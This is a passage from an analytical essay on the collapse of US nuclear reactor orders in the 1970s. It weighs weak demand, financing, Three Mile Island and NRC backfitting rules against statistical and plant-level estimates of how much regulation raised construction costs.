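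- the industry's rush to build larger reactors before it had enough experience, sometimes with only 10 per cent of the design complete
- the public's declining trust in the nuclear industry
- competition from independent power producers

The last of these grew out of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers. These producers had no captive customers, so their investors carried the risk of cost overruns. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey and Hultman quote, goes so far as to say that this law halted nuclear construction.

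The dates don't support Bradford's claim, because orders had collapsed three years before Congress passed the law. Independent producers' output kept falling until 1979, when it was 71 billion kilowatt-hours, then rose to almost 400 billion by 1995. Interest rates also peaked five years too late to explain the collapse. Both causes better explain why orders did not return in the 1980s, when a utility that needed more power could buy it from someone else.

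There is also a problem with how Koomey and Hultman weigh the accident against the other causes, because they count some of its effect under those causes. One of them is the loss of public trust, and they call the accident a pivotal event in that loss.

Still, their main conclusion about orders is convincing. A later note, *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey 2013), answers with a plain "no" and reports that 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations from 1960 to 2010 came before the accident. This is consistent with the 52 per cent in the 1983 survey, because utilities kept cancelling reactors after 1982, which made the earlier cancellations a smaller share of the total.

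Even the nuclear industry's representatives blamed weak demand at the time. Scott Peters of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, could easily have blamed the NRC, but around 1980 he told a journalist that utilities had overcommitted and that their growth projections "had to be tossed in the wastebasket".

The early cancellations show that the accident did not start the decline, but they do not rule out regulation as a cause. Safety rules had been tightening since the early 1970s, so they could have contributed to cancellations in 1975 as well as in 1980.

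### Why did utilities cancel more reactors than coal plants?

Slower demand and high borrowing costs also hurt other kinds of power station, but much less than they hurt reactors. From 1972 to 1982, utilities cancelled 100 reactors with a total capacity of almost 110,000 megawatts, but only 39 units that burned coal or other fossil fuels, with a total of about 23,000 megawatts. This comparison is crude because it ignores how many plants of each kind utilities had ordered. But their plans also favored coal. In 1982 they expected to complete about 43,000 megawatts of new coal plants between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, much of which they were likely to cancel. Utilities still wanted some new power stations, so low demand cannot be the only reason they stopped ordering reactors.

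Part of the difference comes from the size and cost of reactors rather than from safety rules. The average cancelled reactor was nearly twice as large as the average cancelled fossil unit, which made it harder to fit into a slowly growing power system. Reactors also cost 30 to 100 per cent more to build than coal plants, and their final cost was harder to predict. A utility short of money and unsure of demand would naturally give up its largest and slowest projects first.

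Nuclear power had also become more expensive relative to coal. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* calls this the biggest incentive to cancel reactors instead of coal plants. After inflation, nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Coal plants also took 40 to 50 per cent less time to build. A 1982 Energy Information Administration study found that new reactors would have a clear cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

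The comparison with coal is therefore a good objection to explaining the collapse by demand alone, but it does not show that regulation was responsible. Coal plants also faced stricter rules, mainly on pollution. GAO concluded in 1981 that changing requirements and regulatory delays had made power projects of all kinds more expensive but had not harmed utilities' ability to supply enough electricity. Regulation could explain the difference between coal and nuclear only if it raised the cost of reactors much more than that of coal plants.

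### Why did utilities abandon half-built reactors only after 1979?

Utilities abandoned 18 reactors after starting construction, all between 1980 and 1982. These cancellations are the strongest evidence in the survey that the accident made a difference, because the new rules that followed it applied to plants already under construction.

But the same pattern could have appeared without an accident. Most of the reactors that utilities cancelled in the mid-1970s were not yet under construction. By 1980, according to the survey, no planned reactor was still at the "paper" stage, so utilities could only cancel more advanced projects. Interest rates were also at their highest in these years.

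None of the 18 reactors was a third complete. The most expensive loss was in Washington State, where the Washington Public Power Supply System gave up two units that were about 25 and 17 per cent built, at a combined cost of more than $2.2 billion. According to the survey, a private utility could generally start recovering its costs sooner by cancelling a plant than by postponing it. A company short of cash might therefore abandon a plant it would otherwise have finished later.

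Construction times offer some evidence that the accident slowed plants already being built. Koomey and Hultman found that the fastest builders took about five years to finish reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, but considerably longer for those begun in 1973 and 1974. They suggest that these later plants were already too far along to change easily when the new rules arrived, though they call the data "suggestive, but not conclusive". The accident probably led to the cancellation of some struggling projects, but it is much less likely to have stopped new orders, which had almost disappeared by then.

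### Did earlier regulation reduce orders?

Regulation was getting stricter well before the accident. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC had to weigh each proposed reactor's environmental effects against those of alternatives. Ehrlich's figures show the average wait for a construction permit rising from 21 months for permits issued in 1971 to 35 months for those issued in 1972. GAO (1977) reported that long lead times had contributed to high capital costs and sometimes to cancellations. Keller (1977) told Congress in *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes* that many obstacles to shortening lead times remained.

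In its 1983 survey, the Energy Information Administration found that utilities cited each main reason for cancelling reactors fairly evenly from 1972 to 1982, except for lost cost advantage, which became more common later. Utilities were therefore already complaining about regulation before Three Mile Island, and the accident does not seem to have made that complaint much more common.

Stricter regulation does not easily explain the collapse in orders, because orders boomed just after the rules tightened. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972, the year the average wait for a permit jumped, and 41 in 1973. If the stricter rules deterred utilities, the effect did not appear until 1975, after demand had slowed and capital had become scarce.

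The rules of 1971 and 1972 could still have discouraged orders several years later, because a utility might learn what a new rule costs only when its contractors start building. But the sudden stop in 1974 and 1975 looks mainly like a response to demand and finance. Regulation more plausibly explains why orders did not recover, because utilities that later needed new plants had little reason to choose reactors once nuclear power had lost its cost advantage. Regulation's share of the blame for that depends on how much it added to the cost of building a reactor.

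## How do new safety rules raise the cost of a reactor already being built?

A new safety rule costs much less to meet while a reactor is still being designed than after construction has started. In the 1970s, American regulators kept adding rules while utilities were building dozens of reactors. The AEC, and later the NRC, issued regulatory guides that set out acceptable ways to design and build a plant, and the number of these guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

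That count comes from Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant and critic of the nuclear industry. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, quotes his 1981 book at length in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, also blamed changing rules in a 1990 book chapter, which a blog reposted as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). Their agreement on this point carries some weight because they disagreed about whether the country should build reactors.

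### How does one rule lead to another?

A new safety rule usually follows an accident, a test or a new calculation that exposes a weakness. The regulator writes a requirement and applies it to plants under construction. Engineers redraw part of the design, and workers alter or tear out whatever no longer fits. The opening date slips, and the utility pays interest for longer on the money it has already spent. A longer build also leaves more time for another accident or finding elsewhere that leads to another requirement. Regulators seldom withdraw requirements, which is why critics call this regulatory ratcheting. Cohen used a separate term, "regulatory turbulence", for the disruption caused by changing the rules during construction.

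The disruption from a new rule can cost more than the equipment it requires. If an engineer knows in advance that a pipe must pass through a beam, the manufacturer can make the beam with a hole for it. If the beam is already in place, workers have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers have to reroute the pipe, which may then get in the way of something else. Other crews may have to stop in the meantime, and a nuclear site could have up to 5,000 construction workers.

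A 1980 study that IFP cites found that workers at nuclear sites lost about 11 hours a week to missing materials or tools, 8 hours to crowding or coordination with other crews, and under 6 hours to redoing work. New rules probably contributed to all three losses, but poor planning can also leave a crew without tools.

Rule changes also weakened contractors' incentive to keep costs down. Nobody could fix the scope of the work in advance, so utilities often hired contractors on "cost-plus" terms, which covered whatever the contractor spent and added a fee.

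But some of this rework would have happened under fixed rules. Critics of the industry blamed a "design-as-you-go" approach when they spoke to researchers for *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA agreed that utilities had begun construction with incomplete designs. If engineers have not yet decided where the pipes will go, some pipes will run into beams even if the rules never change. OTA also noted that a design change made after the construction permit is not necessarily a backfit, because much of the design did not exist when the regulator issued the permit.

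### How can 30 per cent more work add 60 per cent to the cost?

Suppose a utility plans to build a plant for $1,000, paid in equal amounts at the end of each of five years, and borrows at 10 per cent interest. When the plant opens, it has cost about $1,220. If new rules require $300 of extra work, paid for in equal amounts at the end of each of three further years, the plant costs about $1,960.

The extra $735 consists of $300 for the rework, about $31 of interest on that $300, and about $404 of interest on the original plant while it sits unfinished. More than half of the increase is therefore interest on money the utility had spent before the rework began.

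This calculation overstates the real burden if prices are rising, because the utility repays its lenders in dollars that are worth less. If inflation is 7 per cent, a 10 per cent loan has a real interest rate of about 3 per cent.

| | Original plan | With rework | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on work | $1,000 | $1,300 | 30% |
| Total cost at 10% interest | $1,221 | $1,956 | 60% |
| Total cost at 3% real interest, in constant dollars | $1,062 | $1,469 | 38% |

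*The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* contains a similar calculation for delay alone. With 7 per cent inflation, 12 per cent interest and component prices rising by 9 per cent a year, stretching a project from eight years to twelve raises its cost by about half in current dollars, but only about 14 per cent in constant dollars.

In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Komanoff (1985) argues that most of the savings from building faster are illusory. At 10 per cent interest, he says, customers are no better off with a $3.0 billion reactor today than with a $3.3 billion reactor next year, because they keep their money for another year. He is right about customers who could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, but the utility still has to borrow the extra money, and many utilities struggled to do so in the 1970s. Still, his argument implies that the added work did more lasting economic damage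 than the delay.

An increase of 38 per cent could stop a utility from choosing nuclear power. Komanoff reports that a reactor could typically cost 20 to 40 per cent more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same lifetime cost, because its fuel was cheaper. If the two would otherwise have cost the same to build, the rework in this example uses up nearly all of the reactor's advantage. The utility's next choice between nuclear and coal would be close even if everything went to plan, and it would have good reason to expect more changes.

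The regulator can therefore stop utilities from ordering reactors even if it approves every application it receives. Cohen noted that state commissions required utilities to supply power at the lowest possible price, so a utility that expected a reactor to cost more than coal could hardly justify ordering one. The two-step licence added the risk that the utility would never be allowed to run the finished plant, a risk the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) calls the "Utility Director's Dilemma".

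### What did the new rules change inside a plant?

Many of the new requirements concerned quality assurance, the inspections and records that prove a builder has used the right parts and installed them correctly. Until 1975, builders could use ordinary structural steel supports in nuclear plants. By the early 1980s, they had to use supports that cost two to three times as much as ordinary ones of the same quality, almost entirely because of quality control, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*.

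Inspectors could also make a reasonable standard unreasonable by reading it too literally. Fillet welds, a common type, vary in width along their length, and designers specify an average width. OTA found that an inspector who read the code strictly might reject a weld that was slightly too narrow at any single point. Builders responded by making all their welds thicker than necessary, which took considerable time. The NRC was only partly to blame, because the industry had written many of these codes itself, often in a hurry, as voluntary guidance that the NRC then enforced word for word.

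At Diablo Canyon in California, paperwork slowed even trivial changes. In an ordinary power station, if one component blocked another, workers would move it. At Diablo Canyon they had to tag and document the conflict, send the paperwork to an engineer, and wait for an approved drawing. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. During each wait, the crew moved to another job, then came back and set up again. The owner could also trace the wire in each safety-related circuit to the crew that installed it and the reel it came from.

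Inspectors sometimes found serious problems. OTA considered the regulatory delays at the Zimmer plant in Ohio an appropriate response to evidence of improper construction. Without records, the NRC would have had little way to check work already buried in concrete.

The fire rules also followed a real failure. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set the sealing material on fire. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, including backups, because the cables for the main and backup systems ran close together.

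In 1980 the NRC adopted a rule that gave utilities several ways to protect these cables. They could keep the two sets at least 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them, and install fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment. Or they could enclose one set in a barrier that would withstand a fire for three hours, or for one hour if they also installed detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment. These measures are fairly easy to include in a new design. In a plant where the cables are already in place, workers might have to reroute them through crowded rooms or build barriers around them. OTA reports that hundreds of people were still making changes at Browns Ferry after the plant had operated for a decade.

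In the late 1970s, earthquake rules required builders to replace simple pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with "snubbers", shock absorbers that cost many thousands. The new supports also had to fit the pipes much more tightly. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the extra restraints could strain the pipes when they expand with heat in normal operation, and could make some equipment almost impossible to reach for inspection. Supports meant to protect the plant in a rare earthquake could therefore make failures in ordinary operation more likely.

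### What did the NRC require after Three Mile Island?

The NRC's action plan after the accident contained about 180 requirements of varying importance. According to OTA, the agency developed it with little comprehensive analysis and did not tell utilities which requirements to meet first. A utility could therefore spend scarce engineering time on a minor change while a more important one waited.

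One utility spent $26 million on backfits in 1980 alone and expected the changes prompted by the Three Mile Island accident to cost $74 million in the long run. These changes also carried some risk. While the Crystal River reactor in Florida was running, its owner tried to install a monitor that shows how close the cooling water is to boiling. This set off a series of unplanned events, though the reactor eventually shut down safely.

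The changes probably made reactors safer overall. OTA cites a study that found they may have cut the chance of a large accident by as much as a factor of six at some plants. But nobody had comprehensively measured the gains and losses in safety from backfits in general, so it is hard to say how much of the money was well spent.

Emergency planning required relatively little construction. Each plant needed an emergency operations facility, a separate building where staff could monitor an accident and inform the public. GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) includes a photograph of one that served two power stations in Illinois. The greater danger was delay, which Shoreham's owner faced when state and local governments refused to help plan an evacuation.

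### Were rule changes the main cause of delay?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks rule changes raised costs the most. Its paper *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* calls applying new safety requirements to plants under construction the best-documented cause of rising US reactor costs. OTA studied delays and, like Ehrlich, concluded that regulation was not their main cause. It added incomplete designs, late deliveries and falling productivity to the weak demand and money problems Ehrlich had found. It accepted that backfits had delayed some plants, especially after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, but found that good managers had limited the damage at others.

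The two conclusions are compatible, because a rule can raise costs without causing most of the delay. OTA's list also includes some effects of regulation. OTA attributed part of the fall in productivity to plants becoming more complicated, and safety rules were one reason they did.

Construction times suggest how the new rules raised costs. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* groups reactors by the date of their construction permits and measures lead times from the permit to commercial operation. Average lead times rose from about 60 to 80 months for permits issued between 1966 and 1971, then to 120 months for those issued between 1971 and 1974. They fell to about 100 months for permits issued from 1975 to 1977.

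The last group was not the slowest, even though it faced the most rules from the start. Its builders seem to have done better because they knew more of the requirements in advance and could plan for them. This suggests that much of the delay came from requirements builders hadn't expected, rather than from strictness alone. The evidence is thin because the last group was small and many of its plants were unfinished, so their lead times were partly estimates.

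Komanoff also asked analysts to distinguish stricter rules from changing rules, and said most discussions ignored the difference. He thought costs rose because new and stricter requirements expanded projects during construction and because managers failed to adapt.

### How did the NRC change plants without issuing orders?

Since 1970, the regulator had been able to order a backfit if it would provide "substantial additional protection". OTA found that the NRC had never formally used this power. It made changes through bulletins, guides and meetings instead.

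This worked, according to GAO, because installing extra equipment was usually cheaper for a utility than risking a delay. NRC staff reviewing an application for an operating licence would ask whether the plant needed some additional safety measure. The utility could argue, but its plant might sit idle until the NRC settled the question. In the earlier example, the completed plant costs almost $200 a year in interest, so its owner would save money by agreeing to a pointless $100 change that avoided a one-year delay.

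Two utilities spent about $100,000 per plant to install instruments that measure a chemical used to control the nuclear reaction, because NRC staff had raised concerns. The NRC later decided that accidents involving the chemical were not a significant risk to the public. The agency also found that its revised tests for emergency diesel generators had made the generators less reliable.

GAO found that NRC staff had not analysed whether individual backfits would substantially improve safety. Because utilities usually gave in, the NRC rarely had to defend its requests. But GAO's examples do not show how often the staff were wrong, and some of the staff's questions surely led to useful changes.

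### Does "as low as reasonably achievable" let costs rise without limit?

Radiation rules are another possible source of ratcheting. They require a plant to keep doses below the legal limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

Jack Devanney argues that ALARA inevitably pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its competitors. Suppose a coal plant produces electricity for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and a reactor could do it for 4. A regulator might consider another cent's worth of protection reasonable, because the reactor could still compete. If engineers then found a way to save half a cent, the regulator could ask for another half-cent's worth. The reactor would never become cheaper than coal, however much the technology improved.

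The argument works only if regulators judge what is reasonable by what the plant can afford. They can instead compare the cost of a measure with the radiation dose it prevents. OTA describes an NRC guideline that valued each man-rem avoided at $1,000. A man-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The Three Mile Island accident gave about two million people an average of one thousandth of a rem each, or 2,000 man-rem. Under the guideline, preventing that exposure was worth about $2 million, regardless of how profitable the plant was. But the guideline was experimental and played no part in licensing decisions at the time.

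Devanney's argument also doesn't explain why reactors became so much more expensive than coal plants. If regulators stopped raising costs once nuclear power lost its advantage, reactors should have cost at most 40 per cent more to build than coal plants. Komanoff found that reactors built in the 1980s cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. A half-built reactor can bear higher costs than a new one, because the owner has already spent much of the money and cares only about the cost of finishing. That might explain why owners kept paying, but the extra cost would then come from changes during construction, which can happen without ALARA.

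Devanney admits he cannot name a single regulation responsible for the rise in costs. He quotes a 1982 paper by Crowley and Griffith, who visited plants and concluded that the regulations had not directly caused the increase. They blamed NRC and industry staff who pursued "zero risk" and "zero defects" in an adversarial, legalistic system. An engineer's judgement was hard to defend at a hearing, so both sides preferred complicated analyses and methods the NRC had already accepted. ALARA may have encouraged this attitude, but there is little evidence that the principle itself drove most of the increase.

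### How did the NRC try to limit backfits?

By the end of the 1970s, the Kemeny commission had complained that the 1970 backfit rule did not make the NRC systematically consider improvements to older plants, while other critics thought it let the agency demand changes without considering their cost. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's regulatory reform task force said that past backfitting had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have made plants less safe.

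The NRC first tried to control backfits in 1981, when it set up a committee of senior managers to review proposals that affected several plants. GAO found that staff kept imposing other changes without the required analysis, partly because they disagreed about what counted as a backfit.

In October 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule on when it could require backfits. A backfit now had to substantially increase protection, and its benefits had to justify its direct and indirect costs, including the cost of delaying construction. The rule defined backfits to include changes required by new staff interpretations of existing rules, as well as those required by new rules.

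The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 backfit rule in court, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument but struck down the rule. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the judges held that the NRC must ignore cost when deciding what that means. It may weigh costs and benefits only for improvements beyond that level. The rule did not make this distinction clear, because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost when it revised its view of what was adequate.

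The NRC issued a corrected version of the backfitting rule in 1988, which NRC (1998) describes as substantially the same as the rule in force a decade later. The court upheld it in July 1989 (*Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, ELR, 1989). Under the rule, the NRC will also not hold up a licensing decision while it analyses a backfit (*Backfitting*, Code of Federal Regulations). This weakens the pressure that had led utilities to accept changes they thought unnecessary.

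The limits still leave the NRC considerable freedom. It can require a change regardless of cost if it decides the change is necessary for adequate protection. It can also justify other changes without quantifying their benefits, as an NRC table shows it did for part of its 2011 emergency planning rule. OTA warned in 1984 that a strict cost-benefit test would probably be unworkable because nobody could fully quantify improvements in safety.

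Reactors under construction in 1985 had weaker protection against new NRC staff positions than later reactors would. The NRC's *Plant-Specific Backfit Procedure* treats a new position as a backfit from the date of the construction permit only if the NRC issued that permit after 1 May 1985. For older permits, which covered every reactor then being built, protection began six months before the NRC formally accepted the application for an operating licence.

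The court settled the rule more than a decade after the last reactor order, too late to show whether the limits could have prevented the halt. The limits also didn't bring orders back in the 1990s, but this is weak evidence against the view that regulation caused the halt, since utilities still had other reasons not to build and may have doubted that the NRC would keep to its new limits.

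## How much of the rise in US construction costs came from regulation?

Nobody has measured regulation's share of the rise in reactor costs. Published estimates run from about 20 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and they cover different plants, years and kinds of cost. They differ so widely partly because safety rules multiplied in the same years that plants grew larger and construction workers became less productive. Badly run projects also took longer, so they were subject to more new rules.

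### How much did costs rise?

The most detailed figures come from a 1986 Energy Information Administration analysis of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Earlier researchers had relied on the total costs that utilities reported, which add up dollars from different years and depend on accounting practice. The agency used the utilities' half-yearly construction reports and a good deal of unpublished data to estimate each plant's overnight cost in 1982 dollars.

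Including financing, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt and those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. Overnight cost made up about $1,800 of the $2,400 increase, so the later plants took far more labour, material and equipment to build. Interest and rising prices during construction made up the other $600. Interest added so little partly because inflation exceeded interest rates in five of the years from 1971 to 1981. High interest rates therefore explain only a small part of the rise in real cost.

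| Construction began | Owners' estimate at the start | Final overnight cost | Lead time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 112 |

(Costs are overnight costs per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. Eight plants in the last two groups were still about 10 per cent short of completion, so their final figures are estimates.)

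Between the first group and the 1974–75 group, the final cost rose by $1,723 per kilowatt, but owners' estimates at the start of construction rose by only $317, less than a fifth as much. New rules during construction could explain the difference, but so could bad estimating. Even when plants were 90 per cent complete, their owners underestimated the final overnight cost by an average of 20 per cent, and few new rules can have been introduced that late.

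### How much did the 1986 study attribute to regulation?

The Energy Information Administration ran a regression on 67 of the plants to estimate how overnight cost varied with each of several characteristics when the others stayed the same. These included size, region, start date, lead time, the builder's experience, and whether the utility managed construction itself. Together they explained 83 per cent of the variation in overnight cost.

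The agency had no direct measure of how much regulation each plant faced. It tried an index of the number of regulations in force, and then the country's total nuclear capacity, but neither predicted cost any better than the date construction began, so it used that date. Each later starting year added about 9 per cent to overnight cost.

That 9 per cent includes the effect of anything else that changed steadily over the period. The nuclear industry was gaining experience, which should have made plants cheaper, so the figure may understate the effect of regulation. But productivity was falling across the construction industry, which would have made plants more expensive regardless of regulation, so the figure may instead overstate it.

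A plant that took 1 per cent longer to build also had a 1.2 per cent higher overnight cost. Overnight cost excludes interest, so delay alone should not raise it. The increase must come from something else that tends to happen on slow projects, and the agency suggested rework to meet new rules, idle or rehired workers, poor morale and weak management as possible causes.

By a rough calculation from these two results, starting a plant eight years later doubles its cost, at 9.2 per cent a year, and the increase in lead time from 91 to 132 months raises it by a further 57 per cent. Actual overnight cost rose to 3.8 times its earlier level. On a logarithmic scale, which turns these multiplications into sums, start date accounts for about half of the rise and lead time for about a third. The regression cannot show how much of either effect came from regulation. Regulation caused nearly 90 per cent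 of the increase if it lay behind everything that both variables measure, but much less if start date mostly reflects falling productivity and lead time mostly reflects poor management.

### Why couldn't the study separate regulation from management?

A badly managed project takes longer, so more new rules take effect before it is finished. Frequent new rules also make a project harder to manage. Both problems appear in the records as a long lead time and a high cost, and the Energy Information Administration concluded that its data could not distinguish the effects of poor management from those of regulation. Separating them would require going through each plant's history to find out why engineers changed particular designs and why crews redid particular jobs.

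The study does contain some evidence that management affected costs. Utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35 per cent less than utilities that hired an outside manager, other things being equal. Their costs also seem to have fallen as they gained experience, whereas an outside contractor's experience made no difference to what the utility paid. The economist Martin Zimmerman suggested that experienced contractors kept the savings as profit. But the agency warned that the 35 per cent saving came mainly from two companies, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison, and might reflect something about them other than who managed construction.

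Two plants in Illinois better illustrate how much costs could differ under the same regulator. Commonwealth Edison began the first Braidwood reactor in August 1975, and Illinois Power began Clinton two months later. Both owners expected to open their plants in 1986. The estimated overnight cost was about $1,830 per kilowatt for Braidwood and $3,270 for Clinton. Clinton was smaller, but by the agency's estimate, size explains a difference of only about 11 per cent. The reactors were also of different types, so new rules may have affected them differently. The most obvious difference, though, was the builders' construction experience, which the agency counted as 110 reactor-years for Commonwealth Edison and 11 for Clinton's contractor.

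Comparing Commonwealth Edison's earlier and later reactors points the other way. In 1968 the company began building two reactors at Zion, in northern Illinois, which cost an average of about $550 per kilowatt. In 1975 it began two slightly larger ones at Byron, in the same part of the state, which cost an average of about $1,540, nearly three times as much. The company was presumably no worse at building reactors by then, so good management could evidently limit the rise in costs but not prevent it. Stricter regulation is the most likely reason for the rise, although lower productivity probably contributed.

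### Did other statistical studies do better?

At least four other regressions were meant to measure the effect of regulation. William Mooz of the Rand Corporation published two, Soon Paik and William Schriver published one, and the fourth was Komanoff's. The Energy Information Administration reviewed all four.

| Study | Plants | Stand-in for regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooz (1978) | 39 | Date of construction permit | $158 more per kilowatt for each later year |
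| Mooz (1979) | 55 | Date of construction permit | $140 more per kilowatt for each later year |
| Paik and Schriver (1979) | 65 | Yearly index of regulation | 55 per cent rise from 1967 to 1974 |
| Komanoff (1981) | 46 | Total US nuclear capacity | About 50 per cent more for each doubling |
| Energy Information Administration (1986) | 67 | Start of construction | 9 per cent more for each later year |

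(Mooz's figures are in 1978 dollars. Paik and Schriver's is the rise in real cost between plants begun in those two years.)

All of these stand-ins for regulation rose almost every year, so none of the studies can distinguish regulation from other trends. Komanoff chose nuclear capacity because, he argued, more reactors expose more safety problems, which lead to more rules, and society will want each reactor to be safer as their number grows. His equation explained 92 per cent of the variation in cost, but this does not identify the cause, because anything else that grew along with the industry would fit about as well.

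Paik and Schriver came closest to measuring regulation itself. They estimated that costs would have risen by 69 per cent instead of 55 if designers had not gained experience and plants had not grown larger. But their index has only one value for each year, so it treats every plant begun that year as equally regulated.

The studies also contradict each other on management. Komanoff found that six plants designed and built by their owners cost more than the other 40, but the agency later found the opposite with a larger sample. Among 34 plants under construction in 1982, Komanoff found that costs were about 30 per cent higher at those designed by the engineering firm Stone & Webster, and 15 per cent higher at five projects that had received stop-work orders.

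Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, estimated how much reactor costs would have risen if they had followed construction prices and interest rates. They didn't use a regression, because they thought the samples were too small and the plants too different from one another. By their estimate, reactors opening in 1976 would have cost perhaps 60 per cent more than those opening in 1972. The reactors actually cost 136 per cent more, so over half of the increase was peculiar to nuclear power.

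Regulation did not necessarily cause that half. Montgomery and Quirk also blamed shortages of labour and equipment in the nuclear industry, which they considered the main cause of rising costs before 1970. For the increases after 1970, they mostly blamed opponents of nuclear power, whose interventions had led to environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. But opponents were apparently not the only source of delay in licensing. In Montgomery and Quirk's own figures, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 9 months for applications filed in 1966 to 28 months for those filed in 1970, even when nobody contested the plant.

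### What did the records of a single plant show?

Christopher Bassett, who worked for Ohio's utility commission, went through the costs of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which rose from $136 million in the original 1967 budget to $650 million when the reactor was finished in 1977. This was roughly what the Energy Information Administration later recommended. The National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980) reproduces his results.

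Bassett attributed $398 million, or 77 per cent of the increase, to changes required by the NRC. The changes themselves cost $195 million. Lost productivity while workers fitted them into a half-built plant cost $72 million, extra interest cost $110 million, and training and testing cost $21 million. Inflation in wages and materials added $86 million, and a larger reactor, a cooling tower and land restoration made up the rest.

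This is the highest estimate of regulation's share, and it is probably too high. Bassett's list has no entry for poor management or bad estimating, so any money the owner wasted had to go under another heading, most likely the NRC's. He also worked in current dollars, which makes spending in the later, more inflationary years look larger.

The National Regulatory Research Institute, which did research for state utility commissions, reached a similar conclusion about reactors due in the early 1980s. It attributed a little over a third of a typical cost overrun to unexpected inflation and interest, and the rest, up to $500 million per reactor, to changing safety requirements "in one way or another".

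The institute also estimated that equally strict but more stable rules might have saved up to 10 per cent of a plant's cost, and better management 4 to 8 per cent. These savings are much smaller than the share it attributed to regulation because they exclude the cost of meeting the stricter standards. But 10 per cent may be too low. Komanoff told the institute that costs might have grown 3 to 4 percentage points a year more slowly if designers had known the later standards from the start. Over eight years, that would have cut the final cost by roughly a quarter.

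### Why can both sides cite the same MIT study?

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) contains two figures that often come up in this debate, and both are easy to misread.

Researchers at MIT found that indirect costs caused 72 per cent of the increase in construction costs from 1976 to 1987. They used a Department of Energy database of estimated costs for a standard Westinghouse plant, divided into 61 headings. The largest increases were in engineering at the builder's head office, supervision on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The basic reactor design stayed the same, so more expensive hardware was not the main cause of the increase.

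Indirect costs are grouped by type of spending, whatever the cause. If an engineer redraws a pipe because the NRC has changed a rule, the cost appears under the same heading as when the engineer corrects a colleague's mistake. The database's compilers blamed new regulations and codes, along with the industry's reaction to them, but they also listed poor coordination between engineering and construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. The 72 per cent figure fits the regulation explanation well, since much of the engineering and supervision involved proving that work met the rules, but we can't tell from it how much of that spending the rules required.

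The second figure is that safety-related interference with construction caused about 30 per cent of the rise in the cost of the containment building from 1976 to 2017. To calculate it, Eash-Gates and colleagues first broke the building's direct cost into its parts. For steel, reinforcing bars and concrete, they calculated roughly:

cost per watt = (volume ÷ plant's output) × (price of material + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

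They then calculated how much each part of the formula contributed to the increase. From 1976 to 1987 the design did not change, but workers installed about 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour. Halving the concrete installed per hour doubles the labour cost of each cubic metre. Productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. That timing suggests that the response to Three Mile Island was partly responsible.

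Finally, the researchers assigned each change to one or more broader causes. "Process interference, safety" covered interruptions by NRC inspectors and other safety staff. "Research and development" covered deliberate changes to designs and methods. "Worsening despite doing" covered other declines in performance, such as those caused by missing tools or poor morale. They attributed the fall in productivity before 1987 to all three. They based these assignments on their knowledge of engineering and checked them against patents, journal articles and a survey of workers, so the 30 per cent figure depends partly on their judgement.

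It also leaves out several effects of regulation. The NRC's detailed rules on quality assurance slowed construction, but the researchers counted this slowdown as research and development. They accepted that safety rules might have contributed indirectly to "worsening despite doing". They left indirect costs out of the main calculation. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

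A bigger problem with using the figure to explain the halt is that about 80 per cent of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. The design allowed air to cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps or operators. That choice cannot have affected utilities in the 1970s, whatever the reason for it.

Supporters of the regulation explanation can cite the 72 per cent, or treat the 30 per cent as a minimum. Their reading is stronger than the sceptics' reading that 70 per cent of the increase had other causes, because the researchers did not try to put every effect of regulation into one category. Neither figure measures regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant.

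### How much do regulators contribute to overruns?

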